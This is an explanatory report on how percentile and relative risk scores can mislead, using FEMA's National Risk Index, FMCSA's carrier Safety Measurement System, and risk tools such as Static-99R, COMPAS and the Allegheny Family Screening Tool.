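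FEMA describes its dollar values as heavily skewed by the contrast between urban and rural areas. Dallas County, Texas, has an expected annual loss of $973 million and a Risk Index score of 99.7, according to *Dallas County*, a page on an unofficial website that republishes the version 1.20 data. There are a little over 3,000 counties, so only about ten rank higher. Dallas's score could rise by no more than 0.3 points, however much its risk grew.

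Dallas ranks so high partly because 2.61 million people live there. Its expected loss is about $373 per resident a year, including the dollar value of deaths and injuries. A county of 10,000 people with the same loss per resident would expect to lose $3.7 million a year, which would put it at only the 26th percentile of the hypothetical distribution. The scores would mislead a resident deciding whether to move between the two counties. FEMA also publishes expected annual loss rates, which suit that question better. They give the share of a community's buildings, population or agriculture that it can expect to lose each year.

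### What the ratings add

Each community also gets one of five ratings, from "Very Low" to "Very High". For risk and expected annual loss, FEMA takes the cube root of each dollar value and then groups the results using k-means clustering, which makes the values within each group as similar as possible. The cube root shrinks a thousandfold difference to a tenfold one. Without it, a few urban counties would dominate the grouping.

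These ratings reflect the sizes of the gaps between values, so they keep some information that the percentiles lose. A boundary tends to fall where values are far apart, and the groups can differ in size. The ratings very probably rest on dollar values, although the 2023 documentation describes clustering the scores. Clustering evenly spaced percentiles would produce five groups of about 20 points each, so scores of 8.9 and 11.3 would both be rated "Very Low". In the documentation's example, 8.9 is rated "Relatively Low" for one hazard and 11.3 is rated "Very Low" for another.

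Like min-max scores, these ratings still don't show the level of risk, since every county would keep its rating if all counties' risk fell by the same factor. The ratings for social vulnerability and community resilience are fifths of the percentile scale, so a fifth of communities will always rate "Very High".

FEMA forms the groups for each hazard separately, which produces some odd results within a single county. Here are six of Dallas's hazards in the version 1.20 figures:

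| Hazard | Expected annual loss, $ million | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| River flooding | 324 | Very High |
| Heat wave | 288 | Very High |
| Hail | 128 | Very High |
| Ice storm | 5 | Very High |
| Winter weather | 1 | Very High |
| Earthquake | 5 | Medium |

In Dallas, winter weather rates "Very High" at $1 million a year because few other counties expect to lose so much to it, while earthquakes rate only "Medium" at $5 million because losses elsewhere are much larger. The website that republishes these figures attributes Dallas's risk mainly to hail and cold waves, two of its highest-rated hazards, but river flooding and heat account for 63 per cent of the expected loss. FEMA's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells users to look for the highest dollar values instead of comparing percentiles across hazards.

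The comparison group can also differ between hazards. Santa Monica, California, is at the 23rd percentile for coastal flooding, but USC Neighborhood Data for Social Change's *Learn More* explains that this ranks it only against other coastal communities. The group excludes inland areas, which have no coastal flooding, so a community with a low percentile can still have a higher coastal flood risk than most of the country.

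### The Social Vulnerability Index and changes between editions

In version 1.19, FEMA took its vulnerability data from CDC's Social Vulnerability Index. That index ranks census tracts on 16 variables, sums the ranks and then ranks the sums, without estimating loss at any stage.

A tract's score can rise between editions even if fewer of its residents are poor, because the score measures only how the tract ranks against others. The rise may come from changes in the tract, changes in other tracts, sampling error or new boundaries. Finding out whether the tract itself has become more vulnerable requires comparing the underlying percentages.

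Ranking the totals also magnifies changes near the middle and shrinks those near the extremes. If the 16 variables were unrelated, most tracts' totals would lie close to the middle value of 8. A rise of 10 percentile points on one variable would lift a tract's overall score by about 3.5 points near the middle, but by only about 0.2 points near the 99th percentile. Real variables such as poverty and unemployment tend to rise together, which spreads the totals out and weakens the effect, but a small change can still move a tract near the middle a long way in the ranking.

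CDC scored Puerto Rico's tracts only against each other, so their scores could not be compared with those in the states. FEMA recalculated them by finding where each Puerto Rican community would rank among the communities of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, whose scores it left unchanged. Adding new communities to a ranking can reverse the order of existing ones, but this method prevents that.

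FEMA recommends using only expected annual loss for comparisons over time, because it has changed how it scores risk between versions. Even expected annual loss needs care when comparing version 1.20 with earlier versions, because FEMA revised the historic loss ratios for all hazards and improved its methods for tsunamis, inland flooding, landslides and volcanic activity. FEMA's *Tornado Risk Index Rating, County, National Risk Index* (2025) also gives building and population values in December 2024 dollars, while version 1.19 used 2022 dollars. A county's expected loss may therefore rise because of inflation or a better method, even if the hazard hasn't changed.

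### A new source of vulnerability data

In late 2025, FEMA switched the vulnerability component from the CDC index to the Community Resilience Estimates, which measure social vulnerability despite their name. The Census Bureau (2026) bases the estimates on ten topics, including poverty, disability, age, health insurance and internet access. Unlike the CDC index, they do not include racial and ethnic minority status or mobile homes.

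The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has criticized the change. GAO's *Disaster Risk* (2026) reports that FEMA's own working group considered the Census estimates in 2022 and found them unsuitable. The group feared that errors in the data and models could make more vulnerable communities appear less vulnerable, and vice versa. FEMA officials told the auditors that they had evaluated the estimates internally and found them suitable, and that they adopted them to align better with the administration's priorities while still complying with the law.

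FEMA compared the old and new vulnerability values and found differences in more than half of counties. It did not calculate how the new source affected the composite risk scores, which is what a sensitivity analysis would do. The Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, says it did do a sensitivity analysis and doesn't need to do more because it plans no further data updates. GAO replies that comparing one input is not enough.

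GAO has the stronger argument, because it is hard to predict how much the scores will change from how much the input changes. The vulnerability data can change a county's risk value only through the community risk factor, and even a large change in that factor hardly affects the percentile of a county near the top. The change matters more for counties in the middle. In the hypothetical distribution above, a county whose factor rose from 1.0 to 1.2 would climb from the 50th percentile to about the 55th if all other counties stayed the same.

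### Checking the estimates against losses

A percentile can be tested only for discrimination, by checking whether communities with higher scores later suffer more. An expected annual loss in dollars can also be compared with the average loss over later years, to see whether the estimates are too high or too low overall. The Social Vulnerability Index allows only the first test.

According to GAO, FEMA checks whether its hazard frequencies follow known geographic and historical patterns, and it compares expected annual losses with documented annual averages. These checks can catch figures that are too high or too low, but they are weaker evidence that the index predicts future losses, because FEMA derives its loss ratios from records of past disasters. A stricter test would calculate the estimates from data up to a given year and compare them with the losses that followed.

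Rare disasters are the hardest to estimate. For most hazards, FEMA calculates frequency by dividing the number of past events by the length of the record, so a county that has escaped a rare disaster by chance looks safer than it is. To reduce this error, FEMA assigns minimum frequencies to some hazards, such as ice storms and landslides. It considers earthquakes the only rare hazard with probabilistic data good enough for accurate estimates. It treats its records of past losses as a lower bound, since some losses go unreported.

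FEMA tells users that a community with a low rating can lose more in the coming year than one with a high rating. This can happen with any rating based on long-run averages, and FEMA does not claim to predict next year's losses.

### FEMA's reasons for relative scores

FEMA intends the index for broad national comparisons, particularly by communities that lack the staff or software to combine many datasets themselves. A 2022 law requires the president to designate "community disaster resilience zones" among the communities most at risk and in need. FEMA uses the index to choose these zones, which requires only a reliable ranking of communities.

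Another reason is the quality of the data. FEMA calls the dollar risk values an "absolute basis" for its scores, but it advises against using the index as an absolute measurement of risk, because national datasets are often less accurate than local ones and errors can spread through the calculation. This justifies caution about the dollar figures, but it does not favour percentiles, because the same errors affect the ranks. Among counties in the middle of the ranking, where dollar values are close together, a 20 per cent error in dollars can shift a score by several points. State officials told GAO that the index misrepresents sparsely populated areas because consistent data are lacking, and ranking those areas would not correct this.

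Planners have found uses for the results. Maryland's emergency department, for example, used the data to identify communities with both a high risk of coastal flooding and poor access to transport. But some emergency managers who sent GAO written comments saw little value in the index for their plans and weren't sure how it fitted into them. FEMA advises communities not to allocate money for risk reduction directly from the index, and to consider local knowledge and benefit-cost analysis as well. A benefit-cost analysis of a flood wall requires the expected loss in dollars with and without the wall, and percentiles can't provide those figures.

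## Percentile safety scores for US trucking companies

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates commercial trucks and buses in the US. Its Safety Measurement System, in use since 2010, ranks companies, known as carriers, by percentile based on their records of roadside inspections and crashes. FMCSA uses these percentiles to decide which carriers to act on, and a high one can lead to an automated warning letter or an investigation.

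### From a violation to an alert

State and federal officers carry out more than 3.5 million roadside inspections a year. FMCSA sorts the violations they find into six categories, such as unsafe driving, vehicle maintenance and hours of service (the limits on how long drivers may work). A seventh category covers crashes.

Each violation has a severity weight from 1 to 10, and recent violations count for more than older ones. FMCSA uses the last 24 months of data to calculate a "measure" for each category. For hours of service, it is

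measure = sum of (severity × age weight) over violations / sum of age weights over inspections

Suppose recent events have an age weight of 3 and older ones a weight of 1. A carrier with two recent inspections and three older ones has 9 weighted inspections. If inspectors found one recent violation of severity 7 and one older one of severity 5, the measure is (7 × 3 + 5 × 1)/9, or about 2.9. FMCSA's *Measure vs. Percentile* explains that this figure depends only on the carrier's own performance. For unsafe driving and crashes, FMCSA divides by the number of vehicles instead of inspections and adjusts for fleets that cover many miles per vehicle.

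FMCSA then sorts carriers into "safety event groups" by how much data it has on them. For hours of service, the groups are 3–10 inspections, 11–20, 21–100, 101–500 and 501 or more. A carrier's percentile is its rank within its group, and a higher percentile means a worse record. This is output ranking, because FMCSA adds up the weighted violations before ranking carriers and doesn't merge the seven percentiles into an overall score.

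A carrier gets an alert if its percentile reaches a threshold. In driver fitness, which covers licences and medical certificates, the threshold is the 80th percentile for most carriers, the 75th for hazardous materials carriers and the 65th for passenger carriers, according to FMCSA's *New Prioritization Methodology* (2022).

### A threshold that always catches the same share

An alert threshold at the 80th percentile flags about a fifth of ranked carriers, however good or bad the industry's record is. The table compares this threshold with a fixed limit on the measure for ten hypothetical carriers in one event group.

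| | Measures of the ten carriers | Above 80th percentile | Above fixed limit of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4, 5, 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Every measure halves | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75, 2, 2.5, 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Every measure doubles | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 16 | 2 | 6 |

If every carrier halves its violation rate, all ten keep their percentiles and the same two get alerts, though one of them now has a measure of 2.5, which was near the middle of the original group. If every rate doubles instead, the other eight carriers still get no alert, including one whose measure is now 8, equal to the worst in the original group.

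The number of alerts can still fall if carriers leave the ranking. Under a revision that FMCSA has approved but not yet introduced, a carrier gets a percentile in most categories only if inspectors have found a violation in that category in the past 12 months. If violations halved across the industry, some carriers would drop out of the ranking, and the fifth that receives alerts would contain fewer carriers.

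### Do carriers with alerts crash more?

FMCSA tested whether its rankings predict crashes by ranking carriers on their records from September 2016 to September 2018 and counting their crashes over the following two years.

| Category | Carriers above threshold | Later crashes per 100 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe driving | 12,786 | 10.32 |
| Crash record | 8,822 | 9.77 |
| Hours of service | 23,493 | 8.54 |
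| Vehicle maintenance | 18,764 | 8.06 |
| Hazardous materials | 490 | 6.55 |
| Drugs and alcohol | 805 | 5.51 |
| Driver fitness | 2,313 | 3.75 |
| Any category | 50,002 | 7.08 |
| National rate | – | 5.00 |

Carriers with at least one alert had a crash rate 42 per cent above the national rate. Their rate must exceed that of carriers without alerts by even more, because the national rate includes both groups. The system therefore has some ability to separate higher-risk carriers from lower-risk ones.

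Alerts in different categories can correspond to quite different crash rates. Vehicle maintenance and driver fitness have the same 80th-percentile threshold for most carriers, but carriers above it had 8.06 crashes per 100 vehicles for vehicle maintenance and 3.75 for driver fitness. The driver fitness figure was a quarter below the national rate.

A higher percentile doesn't always mean a higher crash rate either. In a revised hazardous-materials category that FMCSA tested, the percentile was better at identifying carriers that break rules than carriers that will crash. Raising the threshold from the 80th percentile to the 90th cut the number of carriers above it from 470 to 253, and the group's crash rate fell from 5.77 to 4.91. But the group's rate of "acute or critical" violations, the kinds that investigators treat as most serious, rose from 123.0 to 152.6 per 100 investigations.

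These crash rates are per vehicle, so part of the difference between carriers may come from how far their vehicles travel. FMCSA looked separately at 314 carriers that averaged 200,000 to 250,000 miles per vehicle a year and found 16.63 crashes per 100 vehicles over two years, compared with a national average of 4.91. Rates per mile would show how much of the extra crash risk in the table remains after accounting for distance.

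Carriers with equal percentiles can also have different crash rates within a single category. FMCSA tested ranking driver fitness separately for carriers that mainly run combination trucks (a tractor pulling a trailer) and those that mainly run straight trucks (a single unit). Among carriers above the same percentile threshold, combination carriers had 6.93 crashes per 100 vehicles and straight-truck carriers had 2.05. Both rates were below the averages for all carriers of the same type, which were 8.31 and 2.53 over a two-year period that began three months later. A driver fitness alert therefore did not indicate an unusually high crash rate in either group.

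When straight-truck and combination carriers were ranked together for driver fitness, 1,687 of the 2,066 carriers above the threshold were straight-truck carriers, because inspectors find nearly four times as many driver-fitness violations per inspection at those carriers. Those 1,687 had a crash rate of only 1.97. Separate rankings reduced their number to 1,357 and raised the number of combination carriers from 379 to 507. FMCSA adopted the split for driver fitness but rejected it for hours of service and vehicle maintenance, where the carriers above the threshold had a lower crash rate under separate rankings.

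### Small carriers and the 2014 review

The Government Accountability Office reviewed the programme in *Federal Motor Carrier Safety* (2014). It found that FMCSA had more than doubled its annual interventions between fiscal years 2007 and 2012, largely by sending warning letters. Its main criticism was that most carriers have too few vehicles and inspections for a reliable score.

Chance strongly affects violation rates based on so few inspections. If every carrier had a 20 per cent chance of a violation at each inspection, about 26 per cent of carriers with five inspections would have a violation rate of 40 per cent or more by luck alone, compared with only about one in a thousand carriers with 50 inspections. Event groups prevent FMCSA from ranking the first set of carriers against the second, but luck still affects the rankings within each group. The agency would still send alerts to the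 unluckiest fifth of the small carriers, even though they were no more dangerous than the rest.

The trade magazine Commercial Carrier Journal reported in *GAO report criticizes CSA scoring, calls for changes* that, among carriers with a score for unsafe driving, those with fewer than 20 vehicles were more than three times as likely to exceed the threshold as larger ones. Dividing violations by fleet size may explain some of this gap, since three speeding violations count ten times as much against a carrier with two trucks as against one with 20. GAO's own explanation, in a chart note, was that a high rate from few inspections may reflect greater risk, an imprecise estimate or both.

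GAO tested an alternative that dropped the event groups and scored only carriers with at least 20 inspections or 20 vehicles, depending on the category. It accepted that fewer carriers would have scores but argued that the scores would predict risk more reliably. FMCSA replied that 90 per cent of the industry would not meet this minimum. It argued that large carriers have more crashes because they drive more, but small carriers have higher crash rates as a group. The change would therefore, in its view, turn attention away from small carriers.

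FleetOwner's *Lack of data undermines CSA program, GAO says* reported that GAO also complained that many carriers FMCSA had identified as high-risk had no later crash. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because small carriers often have no crashes even when their crash rate is high. A carrier with five vehicles and the unsafe-driving group's rate of 10.32 would average about 0.5 crashes in two years and, if crashes are independent, would have a 60 per cent chance of having none. A carrier with 20 vehicles and only the national rate would average one crash and have a 37 per cent chance of having none. Counting how many high-risk carriers later crash therefore favours any method that scores only large carriers. GAO was right that many small carriers' ranks are unreliable, but FMCSA had good reason to keep scoring most of the industry.

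GAO recommended that decisions on whether a carrier is fit to operate should allow for the limits of the data. It reported that the Department of Transportation, FMCSA's parent department, agreed to consider its recommendations. FMCSA defended the programme in Transport Topics' *GAO Urges Revisions to CSA’s Safety Measurement System*, saying it was already better at finding crash-prone carriers than the system it had replaced.

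### The 2015 law and the National Academies

In December 2015, Congress passed the FAST Act, a transport law under which FMCSA removed freight carriers' percentiles and alerts from its public website. Passenger carriers' percentiles and alerts stayed public, as did inspection and crash records for all carriers, according to FMCSA's *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024). A business hiring a trucking company can therefore count its crashes and violations but can't see how it ranks. Carriers can log in to see their own percentiles, and enforcement officers can see everyone's. The same law requires FMCSA to review carriers that are among the highest-risk for four months in a row, so the government continued to act on relative risk.

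Congress also ordered a review of the system by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government. The reviewers found it conceptually sound but wanted several improvements (National Academies, *New Report Finds FMCSA’s Safety Measurement System to Be Conceptually Sound*, 2017). They asked FMCSA to spend the next two years developing a more principled method using item response theory, a family of statistical models used in educational testing.

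This kind of model treats violations like exam questions, and estimates from the data how much each type of violation reveals about a carrier's underlying safety. The reviewers thought the existing severity weights relied too heavily on expert opinion.

A statistical model can also show how uncertain a rank is. In an example from the National Academies' *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017), an inspector wants to find the two worst of five carriers. Carrier 2 has the second-worst estimated score, but the estimate is so uncertain that the carrier has only a 60 per cent probability of being among the worst two. Carrier 3 has a slightly better score but a 96 per cent probability. An inspector who relied on the scores alone would choose Carrier 2, even though Carrier 3 is more likely to be among the worst two.

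The reviewers saw good reasons to use both absolute and relative figures. They recommended that FMCSA base alerts on the measures as well as the percentiles, and that it rank carriers against the whole industry as well as within their event groups. With an absolute limit, the number of alerts could fall when every carrier improves, as in the last column of the ten-carrier table. Ranking the whole industry together would show when one event group has a worse record than another.

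FMCSA built and tested an item response model but decided not to use it after completing the study in 2019. The agency considered the model too complex and found that it did not accurately identify carriers for intervention. Five of the seven organisations that later commented on this decision supported it, including the American Trucking Associations, which wanted a method that drivers could understand. The Truck Safety Coalition disagreed and suggested running the model alongside the existing system.

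FMCSA's other tests suggest that elaborate weights do little to help identify carriers with high crash rates. When every violation had a weight of 1, carriers above any threshold had 6.71 crashes per 100 vehicles. Grouping similar violations raised this to 6.74, and giving the most serious groups a weight of 2 raised it to 6.95. The agency also tried weights from regression and item response models before choosing the simple scale of 1 and 2.

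### The revised method

FMCSA announced its revised method in November 2024. The new method simplifies the weights, merges 959 types of violation, with a few additions, into 116 groups, and raises the thresholds for driver fitness and hazardous materials by ten percentile points.

The revision also changes how FMCSA calculates percentiles, to stop them jumping when a carrier moves between event groups. A carrier with ten hours-of-service inspections enters a new group at its eleventh. Even if that inspection is clean and lowers the carrier's measure, its percentile can rise, because violation rates vary less among carriers with more inspections, so the same measure can rank higher. Between December 2020 and January 2021, FMCSA found 1,019 cases in which a carrier's measure fell but its percentile rose by more than one point, with the largest rise being 35.9 points.

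The new method averages the percentiles a carrier would get in neighbouring groups. In FMCSA's example, a measure of 1.41 is at the 51st percentile among carriers with about five inspections and at the 73rd among those with about 13. A carrier with nine inspections is halfway between, so it gets the 62nd. The method would have cut the 1,019 cases to 224 and the largest rise to 10 points.

FMCSA also plans to fix the conversion from measures to percentiles for about a year at a time. During that year, a carrier's percentile will depend only on its own record, much like a fixed-standard score. If the ten hypothetical carriers all halved their measures in March, none would be above the threshold for the rest of the year, but two would be above it again at the next reset.

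FMCSA reports that carriers above any threshold under the revised method had 7.77 crashes per 100 vehicles, 10 per cent more than under the current method. Most of this increase comes from the higher thresholds, which removed 463 carriers and raised the rate from 7.19 to 7.77. The removed carriers had a crash rate of 4.15, below the national rate, which is a good reason to drop them. They were less than 1 per cent of the carriers on the list, but must have operated about 16 per cent of its vehicles to shift the average this far. The new percentile calculation raised the rate only from 7.18 to 7.23, so its main benefit is stability.

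States differ in how often they inspect trucks and record violations. The American Trucking Associations argue that scores often reflect where a carrier operates rather than how safely, and this complaint remains unresolved. FMCSA tested a correction for the differences between states and concluded that it would not help identify high-risk carriers. The agency also wants states to remain free to set their own enforcement priorities.

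The 2024 announcement left the launch date to a later notice. In 2026, *FMCSA 2026 Regulation Changes and Deadlines*, a guide from the compliance company Embark Safety, reported that FMCSA had still not set one. In May, FreightWaves' *13,273 Trucks Got Parked During Blitz Week* (2026) still used the old name for the categories, advising carriers on their "BASIC scores". FMCSA also plans a separate rule on how it judges carriers' fitness to operate, and Land Line's *Flurry of rules from FMCSA headed your way?* (2026) gives November 2026 as the target for a proposal.

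## Percentile risk scores for people in criminal justice and child welfare

Courts, prisons and child welfare agencies also rank people by risk. Static-99R ranks men with a record of sexual offending, COMPAS ranks defendants and prisoners in general, and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool ranks children in families reported to a hotline. All three use output ranking, as FMCSA does with trucking companies, so they avoid the ordering errors that come from averaging ranks. But a judge or social worker often needs to know how likely an event is, which a rank alone doesn't show.

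### The same rank at different base rates

Converting a percentile rank to a probability requires the base rate, the share of the whole group to whom the event happens. Suppose that in two places, people in the top tenth have three times the average risk of reoffending. If the average is 5 per cent in the first place, their risk is 15 per cent, and 85 out of 100 of them will not reoffend. If the average is 20 per cent in the second, their risk is 60 per cent, and 40 out of 100 will not reoffend, even though their percentiles are the same as in the first.

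Relative risk, the ratio of one person's risk to another's, has to shrink at some point as the base rate rises. If the average risk is 40 per cent, three times the average would be 120 per cent, which is impossible.

Similar scores on COMPAS, a commercial tool used in parts of the US justice system, can correspond to very different absolute risks, depending on the outcome. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), divides the ranked raw scores of a norm group, such as a sample of prisoners or people on probation, into ten equal parts. A defendant's decile score, from 1 to 10, is the tenth that contains his or her raw score, so the same defendant can get a different score with a different norm group. COMPAS has separate scales for reoffending of any kind and violent reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with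 their later records. It found that 61 per cent of those who scored 5 or more on the general scale were arrested again within two years, while only 20 per cent of those who scored 5 or more on the violent scale went on to commit a violent offence.

### Static-99R and its percentiles

Static-99R predicts whether a man who has already been charged with or convicted of a sexual offence will face another charge or conviction for one. An evaluator adds up ten items, including his age at release, his earlier offences and whether any victim was a stranger. *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook* (Helmus, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives several ways to interpret the total. The percentiles compare a man with Canadian men convicted of sexual offences, based on four samples totalling 2,011 men. The reoffending rates come from two other sets of samples. One is "routine", meaning nobody had selected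 the men for their risk. The other consists of men whom authorities had already selected as high in risk and need.

| Score | Percentile | 5-year rate, routine | 5-year rate, high-risk group | 20-year rate, routine | 20-year rate, high-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.7 | 2.2% | 7.2% | 4.5% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 48.3 | 4.6% | 11.3% | 8.9% | 22.3% |
| 4 | 79.6 | 9.2% | 17.3% | 17.2% | 32.2% |
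| 6 | 94.2 | 17.6% | 25.7% | 31.2% | 44.5% |
| 7 | 97.2 | 23.7% | 30.7% | 40.2% | 51.1% |
| 8 | 99.1 | 31.0% | 36.3% | 50.3% | 58.0% |

The five-year rates are estimates from a statistical model fitted to the samples, and the 20-year rates are projections. A man who scores 6 is at the 94th percentile, but about 82 out of 100 such men in routine samples have no new charge or conviction for a sexual offence within five years. Applying the routine rates to the Canadian distribution of scores gives an average five-year rate of about 6.5 per cent, and about 20 per cent for the top tenth. The top tenth on Static-99R therefore has about three times the average rate, as in the example above.

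Equal steps in percentile correspond to very unequal steps in risk, as they do with FEMA's dollar figures. An increase in score from 1 to 3 moves a man up 34 percentile points and adds 3.3 percentage points to his five-year rate in routine samples. An increase from 7 to 9 moves him up less than 3 percentile points but adds almost 16 percentage points to the rate.

Ties matter more here than in an index of counties because there are so few possible scores. A score of 2, which 17.5 per cent of men have, can be at the 40th, 48th or 57th percentile, depending on how one treats ties. The workbook puts it at the 48th. Its sample report wrongly describes a score of 6 as higher than those of 94 per cent of men, when the percentile table shows 92.4 per cent scoring below 6 and 3.6 per cent scoring exactly 6.

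A man's percentile can also stay the same while his risk falls. His Static-99R score is fixed at release, but the longer he lives in the community without a new sexual offence, the less likely he is to commit one. Helmus and colleagues account for this by changing how they interpret the score. They expect men of average risk to move to a lower risk level after 10 to 15 offence-free years, and they treat a new conviction for a non-sexual offence as setting a man back 3.3 years. An evaluator who reports only the original percentile omits these changes in risk.

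### Why the developers turned to ranks

The developers of Static-99, the predecessor of Static-99R, published reoffending rates for each score in 2000. By early 2009 they had acknowledged that newer samples did not match those rates, according to a timeline by the psychologists Abbott and Franklin. Later that year they released Static-99R and introduced percentile ranks and relative risk.

The argument for ranks is that they apply across settings more reliably than rates do. Helmus and colleagues put the average five-year reoffending rate in routine samples at anywhere between 5 and 15 per cent. Yet a man who reoffends has about a 70 per cent chance of having scored higher than a man who doesn't, and this figure has been fairly consistent across countries and settings. An evaluator with no local follow-up data can therefore be more confident about which of two men is riskier than about either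 man's probability of reoffending.

In 2012, members of the development team compared Static-99 scores from the 2,011 Canadian men with those of 1,278 men in Sweden and 37,600 in California, and found the distribution highly stable. A given score was therefore about as unusual in California as in Canada. But men with that score may not have reoffended equally often in both places, since two populations can have the same distribution of scores and different reoffending rates. The team warned that a percentile measures how unusual a score is within a reference group and may not correspond to either relative or absolute risk. They recommended that evaluators always report the base rate alongside the percentile.

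Relative risk varies less between samples than absolute risk, but it isn't constant. In the routine samples, a man who scores 6 is 3.8 times as likely to reoffend within five years as a man who scores 2. In the high-risk group, he is only 2.3 times as likely. Selection probably explains much of this difference, because a man with a low score who still ended up in the high-risk group usually has problems that the ten items don't cover. As a result, the choice of comparison samples matters most for men with low scores. Using the high-risk group instead of the routine samples more than triples the estimated rate at a score of 0 but raises it by only about a sixth at a score of 8.

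Helmus and colleagues think that relative risk is often sufficient for deciding who gets treatment or close supervision first, and they suggest percentiles for a prison service that wants to send its riskiest 10 per cent to intensive treatment. (Ties make exactly 10 per cent impossible. In the Canadian distribution, a cut-off of 6 selects 7.6 per cent of men and a cut-off of 5 selects 15 per cent.)

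A court may have to apply a probability rather than a percentile, because some legal proceedings depend on whether a man is likely to reoffend over his lifetime. If the test were a chance above 50 per cent over 20 years, a man with a score of 7 would not meet it on the routine figures, at 40.2 per cent, but would just meet it on the high-risk figures, at 51.1 per cent. He would be at the 97th percentile either way. According to Palo Alto University's summary of their paper, Seung Lee and Karl Hanson, who updated the routine rates in 2021, conclude that anyone reading a score as an absolute risk needs to consider the decision threshold and, where available, local base rates.

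### How jurors read the same score

Giving readers a probability doesn't guarantee that they will use it. Palo Alto University's *Juror Ratings of Risk Appear Dependent Upon Communication Format in Static-99R Reports* describes the design of the best-known experiment on this, by Jorge Varela and colleagues (2014). In the experiment, 211 people who had reported for jury duty each read a tutorial on Static-99R and a description of a man and his crimes. The researchers varied whether his score was 1 or 6, and whether they reported it as a category such as "high", a comparison with other offenders, or the share of similar men who reoffend. Participants then rated, from 1 to 6, how likely he was to reoffend within five years, how dangerous he was, and how far they supported the strictest supervision. The researchers combined the three ratings into one measure.

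Participants told the two scores apart only when they saw categories. When they saw the comparison format, they rated the low-scoring man somewhat lower than the high-scoring one, but the difference was not statistically reliable. When they saw reoffending rates, they rated the two men nearly the same. In the 2021 figures for routine samples, the reoffending rate for the higher score is more than five times the rate for the lower one, 17.6 per cent against 3.2 per cent.

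The most likely reason is that participants relied on their own assumptions about the base rate. Nearly all of them, in every condition, thought the man would probably reoffend within five years. Someone who believes that most such men reoffend is unlikely to find a figure like 3 per cent useful, and those who read about the low score did tend to call the results unimportant and hard to understand. Participants rated the high-scoring man as notably more dangerous when they saw a category, though fewer than one in five men with his score reoffend within five years, so the results don't show that categories are more accurate.

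Another experiment simulated a hearing on whether to confine a man as a sexually violent predator and found a similar pattern over four levels of risk. Mock jurors were more likely to confine the man at higher levels of risk only if the expert used verbal categories. They generally overestimated the chance of reoffending, and more so when the expert described a higher risk in words. *Same Score, Different Audience, Different Message*, which adapted Varela's design, found that perceptions depended on the reader's personality as well as the man's risk level.

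The comparison format that Varela and colleagues tested used risk ratios, not percentiles. Both describe a man only in relation to others, but jurors could easily react differently to "3.8 times the typical rate" and "94th percentile". For example, a juror might mistake the 94th percentile for a 94 per cent chance, which nobody could do with a ratio. The experiment therefore gives only indirect evidence about percentiles.

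Helmus and colleagues, reviewing later research, report that readers tend to perceive the most risk when shown risk ratios or risk levels, and the least when shown reoffending rates. Readers may best tell one man's risk from another's when they see all the formats together. This is a good reason to print the percentile and the rate side by side, which also makes it harder for an expert to choose whichever format suits one party.

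Experts do seem to choose which figures to report. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015), in *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, surveyed 109 experts who evaluate men for such hearings. Most said they gave at least one reoffending rate, but they agreed on little else, and their practices differed depending on whether they usually worked for the prosecution or the defence. For a man with a score of 1, switching from the routine to the high-risk figures raises the five-year reoffending rate from 3.2 to 9.0 per cent.

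### The Allegheny tool's twentieths

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used its Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone calls the child welfare hotline, staff see a score from 1 to 20 or a risk label, and decide whether to investigate. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) documents the second version, which the county has since replaced. That version uses records of earlier referrals, jail, juvenile probation, births and mental health services to predict whether a court will order a child's removal from home within two years.

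To set the 20 scores, the developers ranked past cases by predicted probability and divided them into 20 equal groups. A score of 20 means that a child's predicted probability is in the top 5 per cent of these cases. Each case is a "child-referral", meaning one child on one call, so the same child can appear more than once. The cases came from calls between 2010 and 2014 that the county had investigated.

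About 55 per cent of the child-referrals that scored 20, the top twentieth, ended in removal within two years. That is about three times the average rate in the data used to train the models, which was about 18 per cent (4.43 cases without a removal for every case with one). The top twentieth of men on Static-99R have a five-year rate of about 25 per cent, nearly four times the average for that group. The children's absolute risk of the predicted event is thus more than twice the men's, even though it is a smaller multiple of the average.

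The labels, like the ranks, are not comparable between tools. In the county's test data, 7.6 per cent of the referrals labelled "low-risk" ended with a child's removal within two years, whereas the five-year reoffending rate in routine samples for a man at the 66th percentile on Static-99R is 6.5 per cent.

Staff see only the highest score of any child on the call, so high scores are more common among calls than among individual children. If siblings' scores were independent, 39 per cent of calls about three children would include at least one score of 18 or more, compared with 15 per cent of individual children. Siblings share much of their family history, so the real increase is smaller, but it is still substantial. Under the 2019 rules, a call was "high-risk" if the highest score was at least 18 and a child on it was 16 or younger, and 24 per cent of calls met these conditions. Staff had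 to investigate those calls unless a supervisor overrode the default in writing. The developers' report gives two figures, 43 and 48 per cent, for the share of these calls that were followed by the removal of at least one child within two years. By either figure, most families with the label did not lose a child in that period.

The first version was even harder to interpret because it had separate models for removal and for a repeat call to the hotline, and staff saw whichever score was higher. In the developers' example, if a child scored 12 for removal and 15 for a repeat call, staff would see a 15. Nobody could tell from that number which event it referred to or how likely the event was. The second version dropped the repeat-call model, partly because high scores on it could reflect custody disputes with frequent calls.

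### The dispute over the scale

Marissa Gerchick and colleagues (2023) criticise this scaling in *The Devil is in the Details*, an American Civil Liberties Union audit that uses the county's own data. They argue that the top 5 per cent is a relative measure that people may easily mistake for near certainty, although fewer than half of the individuals with the highest score are removed. That figure comes from a 2018 paper and predates the second version's 55 per cent, but the objection holds for both.

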